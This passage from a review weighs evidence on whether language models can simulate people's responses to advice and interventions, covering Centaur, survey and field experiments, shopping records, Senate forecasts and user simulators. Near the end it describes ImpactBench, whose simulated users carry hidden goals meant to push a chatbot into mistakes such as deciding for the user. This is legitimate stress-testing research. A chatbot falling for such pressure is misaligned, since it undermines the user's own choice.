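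Manning and Horton ran a harder test on new games. They defined 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for earning it, and drew 1,500 at random. After exclusions, 4,249 people each played one. On average, the theory-based agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 and 1.48 times as much as two standard economic models did. Because the games were a random sample, these averages should hold for the whole family of games, though not for other kinds of decision.

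The agents were only modestly accurate in absolute terms, giving people's choices 1.22 times as much probability as a uniform guess over the permitted numbers. That was 1.54 times as much as plain GPT-4o gave, so plain GPT-4o did worse than the uniform guess, with 0.79 times its probability.

A similar approach for savings advice would start with prompts that describe known reasons for lapsing. Researchers would fit the mixture to one group's savings records and check it on people who had received different advice. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why that check has to be detailed. In the study, one model turned earlier human choices into short profiles describing, for example, how strongly someone responds to payoffs. Another model then used the profiles to play 884 new versions of the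 11–20 game.

Na and colleagues scored the simulations on a scale from 0, for random play, to 100, for the match expected between two human samples. When they pooled games that shared a bonus rule, the simulations scored 73.5 with the profiles and 12.2 without. But when they scored each game separately, the simulations without profiles did better. With profiles, the simulations made about the right mix of choices overall, but in the wrong games. An advice simulator with this fault could predict overall uptake well but be wrong about which advice people follow.

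The profiles also transferred poorly to other kinds of choice. When Na and colleagues used profiles from the 11–20 game to simulate games in which people contribute to a shared fund, the simulations scored −68.0, compared with −1.0 for simulations with no profile. A profile built from how someone handles money could likewise worsen predictions of how they would respond to medical advice.

### Training on human choices

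Another option is to train a model directly on what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They trained it to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions, and held out a tenth of the participants for testing.

They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to giving people's choices a typical probability of 64%. The original Llama averaged 0.58 (56%) and specialised psychological models averaged 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

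Centaur also did better than Llama on tasks outside its training data, including a familiar task with a new story, a gambling task with three options where similar training tasks had two, and a set of logical reasoning problems. In the later study of post-training, its average advantage on new tasks was 0.28 standard deviations. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more human-like when it is trained to match human behaviour.

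In the main tests, however, Centaur's input included each person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Someone who has just received unfamiliar advice may have no comparable record. When Gao and colleagues tested Centaur on the 11–20 game, its choices varied, but their distribution still differed from people's.

Other critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a paper on the limits of prediction as explanation, cites a critique entitled "Centaur: A model without a theory". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead, yet it reproduces the human mix of strategies in a task where people can either repeat whatever was rewarded last time or plan ahead using what they know about the task.

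A missing mechanism matters less for forecasting than for explaining the mind, provided the predictions hold up. But without a mechanism, it is hard to tell in advance which new situations a model will get wrong. Advice about saving would be very different from Centaur's training data, because laboratory tasks reveal little about whether someone will still be making a monthly payment a year later.

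## Predicting the effect of an intervention

Giving someone advice is an intervention, like showing them a health message or paying them to get vaccinated. Experiments on such interventions are therefore a useful guide to whether simulated people can predict the effects of advice. In survey experiments, simulations usually predict which interventions work better, but they exaggerate how well the interventions work. They are worse at predicting what people actually do, and there is hardly any evidence that they can predict which people will respond more.

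### Seventy survey experiments

To predict an effect, researchers give a model persona prompts for a sample of people, add the text of intervention A or B, and ask the outcome question. They then average the answers in each condition and subtract:

τ̂ = (average simulated answer after A) − (average simulated answer after B)

If simulated smokers rate their intention to quit at 5.4 out of 7 after one message and 5.0 after another, the predicted effect is 0.4 points.

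In July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published a test of this method in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants, and had GPT-4 play the participants. Its predictions of 469 effects correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The working-paper version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used slightly different data and reported a correlation of 0.85. Steve Bickley notes in a commentary that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

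Leakage is unlikely to explain the result, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training. In the working paper, it was 0.90 for unpublished experiments.

The correlations were lower in another archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. A megastudy tests many interventions against the same outcome at the same time. Part of the reason for the drop may be that interventions designed for the same purpose often have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank. If real effects have a standard deviation of σ and the simulator adds unrelated errors with a standard deviation of e, the correlation is

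r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

If a simulator's errors are 2 points, the correlation between its predictions and the real effects is 0.89 when those effects vary by 4 points, but only 0.45 when they vary by 1 point. Someone choosing between several ways of advising people with back pain would probably be comparing options with similar effects, so the megastudies are the better guide to how well a simulation would rank those options.

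### Right order, wrong size

Bickley reports that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so the correlation can't be used to detect this error. Suppose five messages raise the share of people who follow some advice by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points, and a simulator predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1, but the average error is 3 points, the same as if the simulator had predicted no effect for any message.

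If a simulator predicts k times the true effect, its error is |k − 1| times the size of that effect. Predicting zero gives an error equal to the size of the effect, so a simulator that exaggerates effects more than twofold is less accurate than a forecast of no effect. In the experiments by Park's team, the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times the true size, so the error would be almost four times that of predicting zero.

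If a model exaggerates effects by a consistent factor, dividing its predictions by that factor makes them more accurate. With a correlation of 0.85 and the best possible rescaling, the typical error would fall to √(1 − 0.85²), or 53%, of the standard deviation of the real effects. But the right factor may differ between models and kinds of intervention, and researchers need experiments on real people to estimate it.

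The right order may be enough for choosing which message to test first, but not for choosing between options with different costs. Imagine a clinic that can send patients a letter or phone them to advise them to come in for a check-up, and that values each extra visit at £60:

| Per 100 patients | Letter | Phone call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | £100 | £400 |
| Extra visits in reality | 2 | 5 |
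| Extra visits in a simulation that doubles effects | 4 | 10 |
| Real net benefit | £20 | −£100 |
| Simulated net benefit | £140 | £200 |

The simulation correctly ranks the phone call as more effective, but the clinic would lose money by acting on that ranking. The same mistake can happen when following the advice has harmful side effects.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that GPT-4o usually predicted the direction of an effect correctly but misestimated its size. The experiments were on foreign-policy decisions, and some had a leader decide after hearing from advisers. GPT-4o got the direction right in all three experiments on individuals and in five of six comparisons involving groups. This is weak evidence of skill. Coin tosses would get at least five of six directions right 11% of the time, and these experiments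 tested well-known biases, whose direction is easier to guess than the result of a coin toss.

### How good is 78% on field experiments?

Field experiments test interventions in real settings, often over months, so they are closer to advice than surveys are. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used 276 field experiments from leading economics journals in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus extracted 1,261 conclusions from the papers, for example that housing vouchers reduce employment. It also wrote two alternatives to each conclusion, one with the opposite direction and one with no relationship. GPT-4o read a description of the experiment, reasoned about it and picked one of the three. It picked the paper's actual conclusion 78% of the time.

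Random guessing, which would be right a third of the time, is too easy a baseline. Journals mostly publish experiments that found a relationship, so someone who never picked "no relationship" and chose randomly between the other two answers would be right nearly half the time. Always choosing the direction the experimenters hoped for would probably do better. If that rule were right 65% of the time, for example, GPT-4o's error rate would be only 13 percentage points lower than the rule's 35%.

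Leakage is also a bigger concern here than in the *Nature* study. The papers date from 2000 to 2024, and GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024, which the model should not have seen. But economists often circulate their results for years before publication, so the model may well have seen earlier versions of those papers.

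We can't yet say in advance which predictions will be wrong. GPT-4o was right in nearly every run on 71% of the conclusions and wrong in nearly every run on 18%, so running the simulation again and checking whether the answers agree would not catch most of the mistakes. Chen and colleagues' own analysis gives little support to their claim that the model has particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. In the version with 78% accuracy, topic and tone together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, and this effect was not statistically significant.

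A newer test has stronger baselines and better protection against leakage. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect. The models did not simulate any participants. Vivalt searched for when each result first became public and tested each model only on results that came out after its training data ended. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers.

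| Forecast | Median error (standard deviations) | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| No effect | | 0.040 |

The predicted effects were also about the right size on average. The line relating Astra's forecasts to the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75–83% of the time.

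This is much better than exaggerating effects twofold. We can't tell how much of the improvement comes from asking for the effect directly and how much from newer models, because nobody has compared the two methods on the same trials with the same model. Still, anyone who only wants the average effect of some advice should probably try asking a model for it directly before building a simulated population. Vivalt's trials came with detailed plans, though, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. A chatbot's advice to one person rarely comes with such detail.

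### Realistic answers, inaccurate effects

Fine-tuning can make simulated answers more realistic, but doesn't necessarily make the predicted effects more accurate. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They fine-tuned models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, along a scale from 0 to 1 to match the human ones.

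Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reduced this distance by 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151. The distance was 0.174 for GPT-4o and 0.203 when answers were spread evenly over the scale. The fine-tuned model got slightly worse at predicting individuals' answers, probably because it stopped defaulting to answers near the middle, which limit the size of any error.

Kolluri and colleagues scored each condition separately, so these figures don't measure how well the model predicts differences between conditions. If average support for a policy is 50 without a message and 53 with it, a simulation that produces 52 and 51 is off by 2 points in each condition. But the simulation predicts that the message reduces support by 1 point, when the message increases support by 3.

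The same limitation applies to the study's most impressive result, a 71% drop in the distance between predicted and actual answers when a smaller model was trained on some conditions of an experiment and tested on others. Most interventions change answers only a little, so a model could achieve much of this drop by learning how people usually answer the question and ignoring the new condition.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how accurately the same simulations predicted people's answers and the effects of interventions. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 climate messages and exercises or none. The models predicted people's answers almost as well as regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24–26 points out of 100 compared with 23–24. But the models'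 errors in predicting the effects were about twice as large as the regressions', at around 9 points compared with 4.

The errors were largest for action, which the experiment measured by how many trees participants earned through a task. Including similar people's answers in the prompt as examples made the simulated answers more realistic, but it raised Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting effects on action from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

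One reason may be that the models tie actions too closely to beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among people, but ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations, depending on the prompt. When Li and Ji reversed a message's argument, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the effects on action did not move consistently. All three models were small and old by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

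Models can mispredict an intervention's effect even after fine-tuning on the trial itself. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden, with vaccinations confirmed by official records. In the part of the Swedish trial held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models fine-tuned on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

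When the models were instead fine-tuned on a fifth of the trial's own participants, they predicted vaccination rates accurately. Their predicted effects of the payment were 1.6–2.8 points, close to the 1.6 points in that fifth and well below the 4.7 in the rest. The models had mostly copied the small sample's results, including its chance errors. Across all five Swedish interventions, their typical error in predicting effects was 2.3–3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for predicting no effect and 1.7 for using the small sample's results directly. Chance alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points, so even a trial with thousands of participants could not show whether the models had learned anything about these effects.

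GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, predicted an effect of 4.2 points for the payment. This is the figure in the published paper, which came out before the model's training ended, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data rather than worked out the effect.

### When changing the advice changes the person

Changing the advice in a prompt can also change the person the model imitates, as the earlier example of advice to see a doctor suggested. Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrated this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* by varying the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal price. They asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in other details of the shopping trip. When today's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for competing products.

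These links are reasonable in ordinary data, because expensive shops charge more for most things. But in an experiment, changing today's price can't change what someone paid last month. The simulated customers were most likely to buy at mid-range prices, while real people in a matching survey became less willing to buy as the price rose.

Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt is ambiguous. It can be read as a question about what a customer would do if an experimenter set the price, written P(Y | do(D)), or about what customers do when they happen to see that price, written P(Y | D). These questions have different answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

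With advice, the resulting errors can be large. "Your doctor told you to eat less salt" also suggests that you have high blood pressure. In the following example, the advice makes everybody 10 percentage points more likely to cut down on salt, but the model imagines different people depending on whether the prompt mentions it:

| | Doctor's advice | No advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated people with high blood pressure | 80% | 20% |
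| Cut down, among people with high blood pressure | 60% | 50% |
| Cut down, among everyone else | 20% | 10% |
| Cut down, overall | 52% | 18% |

The simulated effect is 34 points, more than three times the true one. The error can also make good advice look harmful. Suppose people with high blood pressure later score 40 on a health scale and others score 80, and the advice adds 2 points for everyone. The simulated average is then 50 with the advice and 72 without it, so advice that helps everyone appears to lower the average by 22 points.

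Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this problem user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In one of their examples, a model simulates a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. If the coach uses technical language, the model may simulate him as a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks more generally, as someone less active. The two coaches are then talking to different men, so a difference in the men's satisfaction is weak evidence about which coach is better.

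To detect drift, they ask the simulated people about traits that the intervention can't have changed. They then measure how much the answers differ between conditions:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z | A = 1) − P(Z | A = 0)|

Z is the answer about the trait and A is the condition. The result, called the total variation distance, is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. In the salt example, asking whether people had high blood pressure before they saw the doctor would give 0.6. Lin and colleagues found signs of drift in several major model families. The test needs no human data, so developers could easily run it on any simulation of advice. A low score is reassuring only if the trait is relevant, though, and asking about eye colour would not have revealed the problem with the salt advice.

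One remedy is to state the relevant traits in the persona prompt. If the prompt says whether each person has high blood pressure, the simulated effect in the example falls to the correct 10 points. Lin and colleagues found that adding traits closely related to the intervention and outcome reduced the bias, while adding less relevant traits reduced it inconsistently and sometimes increased it.

Mentioning a trait can also make the simulated person pay too much attention to it. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a rule few real shoppers follow strictly. As they added more facts about each person, the predictions first improved and then got worse. A simulated patient whose prompt mentions high blood pressure may likewise think about it more than a real patient does when choosing dinner.

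Gui and Toubia therefore recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the researchers chose the price at random. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still too large to be useful. Fine-tuning on real answers about other kinds of product reduced it to 13 points, and combining the two methods reduced it to 11. Someone simulating the effects of advice could likewise tell the model that a researcher decided at random who would receive the advice, regardless of their health. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but fine-tuning on real answers helped far more in this test.

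### Who responds more than others

Bickley reports that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. This doesn't show that it could predict which groups would respond more. Suppose three messages have effects of 2, 5 and 8 points on women and 3, 5 and 7 points on men. A simulator that predicts 2.5, 5 and 7.5 for everyone has a correlation of 1 within each group, but it predicts no difference between women and men.

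Batistoni and colleagues' models, fine-tuned on data from a fifth of the Swedish participants, could partly predict who would get vaccinated, mostly from answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccines. They still underestimated the effect of the payment. An effect of 5 percentage points changes a standard score for individual predictions by only about 0.002, so a model can score well even if its predictions don't account for the intervention.

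In Li and Ji's study, differences between countries accounted for 12–16% of the variation in the size of the models' errors when predicting effects, compared with about 1% when predicting people's answers. A simulator that correctly predicts the effect of some advice in one country may therefore be wrong about it in another, even if its simulated people seem equally realistic in both.

Few human experiments are large enough to properly test predictions about how an intervention's effect differs between groups. When researchers divide a trial's participants into two equal subgroups, the estimated difference between the subgroups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes about sixteen times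 as many.

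## Simulated actions against recorded actions

Researchers have mostly tested simulated people against real people's answers to questions and choices in laboratory tasks. The vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden instead used official records of who got vaccinated, and a few other studies have used records of votes, clicks and purchases. In the shopping tests, simulated people bought too often and hardly ever gave up. The contrast between stated views and actions is clearest in shopping, because researchers have simulated both what people say they would buy and what they do in an online shop.

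### What people say they would buy

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the respondents' demographic details and the same product descriptions, and had the models answer as the respondents.

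When asked for a number, the models usually answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. The researchers therefore let the models reply in their own words and converted the replies into ratings. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They wrote a reference statement for each of the five ratings and measured how similar the reply was to each statement. If γᵣ is the similarity to the statement for rating r, and γₘᵢₙ is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of rating r is, in the simplest version,

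p(r) = (γᵣ − γₘᵢₙ) / Σ(γₛ − γₘᵢₙ)

Suppose a simulated customer replies "I'd probably try it if it isn't too expensive", and the reply's similarities to the reference statements for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.32, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.44. Subtracting 0.30 from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.14, which add up to 0.40. Dividing each by 0.40 gives probabilities of 0%, 5%, 20%, 40% and 35%, so the average rating is 4.05. The researchers repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

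The method raised the similarity between GPT-4o's distribution of ratings and the human distribution from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. The study is better known for its claim to reach 90% of human reliability. To calculate this, the researchers repeatedly split each survey's respondents in half and correlated the products' average ratings in the two halves. They then divided the correlation between simulated and human averages by the correlation between the two halves.

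A simulator could exceed the human correlation, which they treat as the maximum, because the average ratings in both halves contain chance errors. The same is true of Park and colleagues' retest ratio. If the two halves correlate at 0.64, a simulator that predicted each product's true average rating exactly would correlate with either half at √0.64 = 0.8, for a score of 0.8/0.64 = 125%.

*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the 90% also doesn't measure how well the method predicts sales. Nobody checked any purchases, and the products were only ideas. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that simulated consumers can't fully capture real constraints on buying, such as budgets. They also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others.

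In one of their experiments, they removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompts. Its ratings matched the human distribution very closely, with a score of 0.91, but the 90% measure fell from 92% to about 50%. A simulator could likewise produce a realistic spread of willingness to follow advice, but be much worse at showing which advice people prefer.

### What shoppers do

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on records of 31,865 shopping sessions by 3,526 Amazon customers. Each session began with a search and ended when the customer clicked to buy something or closed the window. At each step, the model received a simplified version of the page's code and a record of what the customer had seen and done so far, and predicted the customer's next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the customer's action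 exactly, including the product clicked or the words typed.

The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models on customers' actions. The records don't include customers' reasons, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to invent a plausible one for each action.

| Model | Next action correct | F1 score for purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, the best prompted model | 11.86% | 20.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.25% | 11.94% |
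| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions | 16.67% | 26.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and invented reasons | 17.26% | 33.86% |

The F1 score measures how well a model predicts whether a session will end in a purchase. It combines precision P, the share of predicted purchases that really happened, with recall R, the share of real purchases that the model predicted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the dataset, 14% of sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same mix, predicting a purchase every time would have a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of about 24%, which is higher than that of any prompted model in the table. Fine-tuning improved on this rule, but by less than it improved on DeepSeek-R1.

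The 11.86% accuracy probably makes the prompted models look worse than they are, because a page can have dozens of links and the same customer might click a different one on another day. The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative. Customers searched 2.82 times per session on average and rarely used filters, while the prompted models tended to stick with the first search, overuse filters and buy too often. One customer searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling. The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the correction, but Claude clicked on a product.

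Lu and colleagues conclude that simulated shoppers may already be useful for testing whether a website is easy to use, but not for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page. Small errors in simulated behaviour can reverse the result of an A/B test, and they can do the same when comparing two pieces of advice.

For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected more information about each shopper. They recorded the Amazon sessions of 51 people over four weeks and asked them about their background, personality and shopping habits. Adding these details to the prompt did not help GPT-4.1 predict the next action. It was right 21.5% of the time with the details and 22.1% without them.

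The models were especially bad at predicting when people would leave without buying. People did this in 40 of the 902 test actions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 never predicted it. GPT-4.1 predicted it 29 times, not far from the actual total, but caught only 5 of the 40 real cases. A model that never predicts leaving gets only 4% of actions wrong for that reason, but if it generated all of a shopper's actions itself, the simulated shopper would never give up on a purchase, just as the simulated saver never lapsed.

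Fine-tuning helped more on these data. Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model predicted 35% of the next actions correctly, compared with 21% for GPT-4.1. Personal details may become more useful after fine-tuning. In *Customer-R1* (2025), removing them from a model trained on shopping behaviour made it worse at predicting when people would leave.

### Three months on a video app

A newer test, reported in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer periods. It used three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping app. The models received each user's profile and earlier behaviour, then predicted actions such as liking a video, buying a product or complaining to customer service.

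The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100 on a combined measure. Three human annotators with the same information averaged 56.1 on a sample of the tasks, so the models were missing patterns that people could find in the records. The annotators' modest score suggests that much of the behaviour is hard for anyone to predict from this information.

Real users took an action, such as liking or buying something, less than 10% of the time. Models such as Gemini 3 Flash overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. Real users were also often angry with customer service, while the simulated users were too polite. A developer who tested a chatbot on simulated users like these would probably see too few complaints about bad advice.

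The simulated users also resembled one another too closely. Among real users, the variation in one person's behaviour over time was about 0.29 times the variation between people. Among simulated users, the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so it would be much harder to tell two of them apart by their behaviour.

### Fourteen Senate races

Elections provide an exact count of what people did. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, contrasts this with a much vaguer quantity, the share of people who would vote for a candidate today. Researchers can also count exactly how many people followed a piece of advice if they record what each person did.

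Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate elections covered 14 competitive races. The researchers created 1,000 simulated voters per state, using population data adjusted to match the 2024 election and current party support. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each would vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with preliminary results and with polling averages from the day of the freeze.

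Freezing the forecasts before the election rules out leakage, because the results did not exist yet. In most earlier tests of simulated opinion, the results could have been in the model's training data. Freezing also stops researchers from adjusting their method after seeing the results. Using a model trained before the election would not prevent this, because a researcher who knows who won can still try several prompts and report the one that worked best.

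| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error after removing the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row is calculated from the first two. Mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so the simulated voters' remaining error is √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points. Subtracting the simulation's average error from its forecasts removes about half of its disadvantage.

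Fourteen races provide much less evidence than fourteen unrelated tests would, because the errors tend to go in the same direction. Democrats did better than the polls predicted in 18 of 22 Senate races (Morris, 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). In five pollsters' final surveys of six close races, every miss of more than 5 points understated support for Democrats (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*).

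If the errors in n races all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent races. With 14 races and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9. The real correlation is unknown, but the shared lean accounts for almost half of the simulation's mean squared error, so 0.5 is a plausible value.

Simulated voters did not improve on the polls in this election, even though models have read a great deal about American politics. But one election is not enough to establish that they would usually do worse. Their forecasts were about 2 points more Republican than the polls, which made them less accurate in 2026. In 2016 or 2020, when the polls understated support for Republicans, the same lean might have made them look better than the polls. The difference between 9 and 10 correct winners is also only one race. Verasight sells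 human surveys, so the result suits its business, although it had less room to influence the outcome because it froze the forecasts.

Another simulation of the 2026 elections erred in the opposite direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated voters invented biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news, then asked whether they would vote in the House elections and for whom. Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation and 8.7 in the polling average, which the researchers saw as a sign of left-wing bias. But Morris projects a final Democratic lead of about 14 points, which would put the simulation slightly closer to the result than the polls were, though one national result could easily be luck. Still, the two simulations show that the direction of the bias can depend on how researchers build the simulated voters.

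In Verasight's simulation of voters, the order of groups from most to least Democratic was usually right, but the differences between them were too small. The errors were largest for young people, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. People with no clear record of similar choices may be equally hard to simulate when they receive advice. The evidence on groups is weaker than the evidence on totals because ballots are secret, so Verasight had to compare its groups with a survey of voters to which it had contributed data.

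In explaining the polls' errors, Morris, who also co-wrote the Verasight report, argues that they mostly measured preferences correctly but misjudged who would vote. In his own polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result. The polls that relied most on voting history to predict turnout seem to have done worst. The equivalent error with advice would be to know who approves of it but misjudge who will act on it.

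### Why actions are harder to simulate

We can't directly compare a correlation on survey ratings with exact matches on clicks, so we can't tell from these studies how much harder actions are to simulate. Actions could plausibly be harder for several reasons, but researchers have tested only some of them.

Habit has the best evidence. Much of what people do is habitual, and a persona prompt rarely describes their habits. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested this by removing users' histories from the prompt. They measured the probability that a model gives a higher score to a case where the user acted than to one where the user didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.49 with someone else's, and 0.52 with no history, only the user's profile and what was on the screen.

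Giving models up to eight times as much history did not consistently improve their predictions. Predictions based on habits can also be wrong when circumstances change, as the turnout models' predictions seem to have been in 2026. And advice often involves doing something the person has never done before.

Training text contains much more of what people say than of what they do, which may explain why models simulate actions poorly. People write reviews of things they bought, but hardly anyone writes about closing a browser window. The gains from fine-tuning on shopping records fit this explanation but don't prove it, because fine-tuning also teaches a model how Amazon's pages work and how rarely people buy. It may also undo a habit from earlier training, since Lu and colleagues suspect that models buy too much because developers optimise them to complete tasks. Researchers could test this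 by comparing models on the same shopping records before and after their assistant training, as Binz and colleagues did with psychology experiments.

Lu and colleagues' models read the code of a page, while customers saw photographs and a layout. This difference could also affect how well the models predict customers' actions, but the shopping studies did not test how much. In the Colgate study, replacing the product image with a text description made most results slightly worse, but that study looked at stated intentions rather than recorded actions.

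Researchers have tested the effect of cost only on what people say they would do. In one study, simulated consumers with money problems were less willing to buy, as real ones were, so models can take account of a tight budget if the prompt mentions it. But neither group had to spend any money, so the study could not show whether the simulation would match people who had to pay.

Most simulations leave out the delay between an experience and the action it influences. Chen, Xu and colleagues used Claude to help trace 180 purchases and similar actions back through users' records. More than 60% depended on something the user had seen or done more than three days earlier, which a simulation of a single session leaves out. Advice can also have a delayed effect, for example when someone remembers it only after their back starts hurting again.

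These studies don't test forgetting or lack of opportunity, which may matter most for advice. The shopping records begin after a customer has come to the site and searched for something, so someone who meant to buy a present and forgot does not appear in them. Suppose a person is advised to exercise every day for 30 days, and an app records the 12 sessions they complete. A simulator could predict exactly what happened in all 12 sessions and still wrongly predict that the person exercised on the other 18 days. Testing for this mistake requires records of the days when the person did not exercise.

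## Simulated people who receive advice

What people tell an adviser changes the advice they get, so a simulated person who describes a problem more clearly than a real one will get better advice. In an Oxford trial of medical chatbots, simulated patients did much better than real people. The strongest evidence for simulation comes from a game in which players can only accept or refuse a recommendation.

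### How a simulated conversation works

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with a chatbot. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, use one to test whether chatbots are good or bad for their users. Each scenario gives the simulator a persona and a reason for seeking help, such as choosing between a design course and a programming course. It also gives the simulator a hidden goal of getting the chatbot to make a particular mistake, such as making the choice for the user. Some turns have a planned move, such as mentioning on the third turn that the enrolment deadline is close.

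The two models then take turns. Leaving out some details, the process is

uₜ ~ U(· | s, Hₜ₋₁)

vₜ ~ A(· | Hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here U is the user simulator, A is the chatbot, s is the scenario and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. The simulator writes message uₜ, and the chatbot, which does not see the scenario, writes reply vₜ. After at most six turns, a third model reads the conversation and judges whether the chatbot showed the behavior being tested.

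Medical simulations often also give the simulated patient a list of private facts. In the health part of *PersonaChatBench* (2026), these are symptoms, medicines and past illnesses, and the chatbot learns each one only if the patient mentions it. The facts stay the same while the patient's trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information vary.

To forecast the consequences of advice, a simulation also needs the user's final decision. ImpactBench doesn't ask for one, because it scores the chatbot.

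### The Oxford trial

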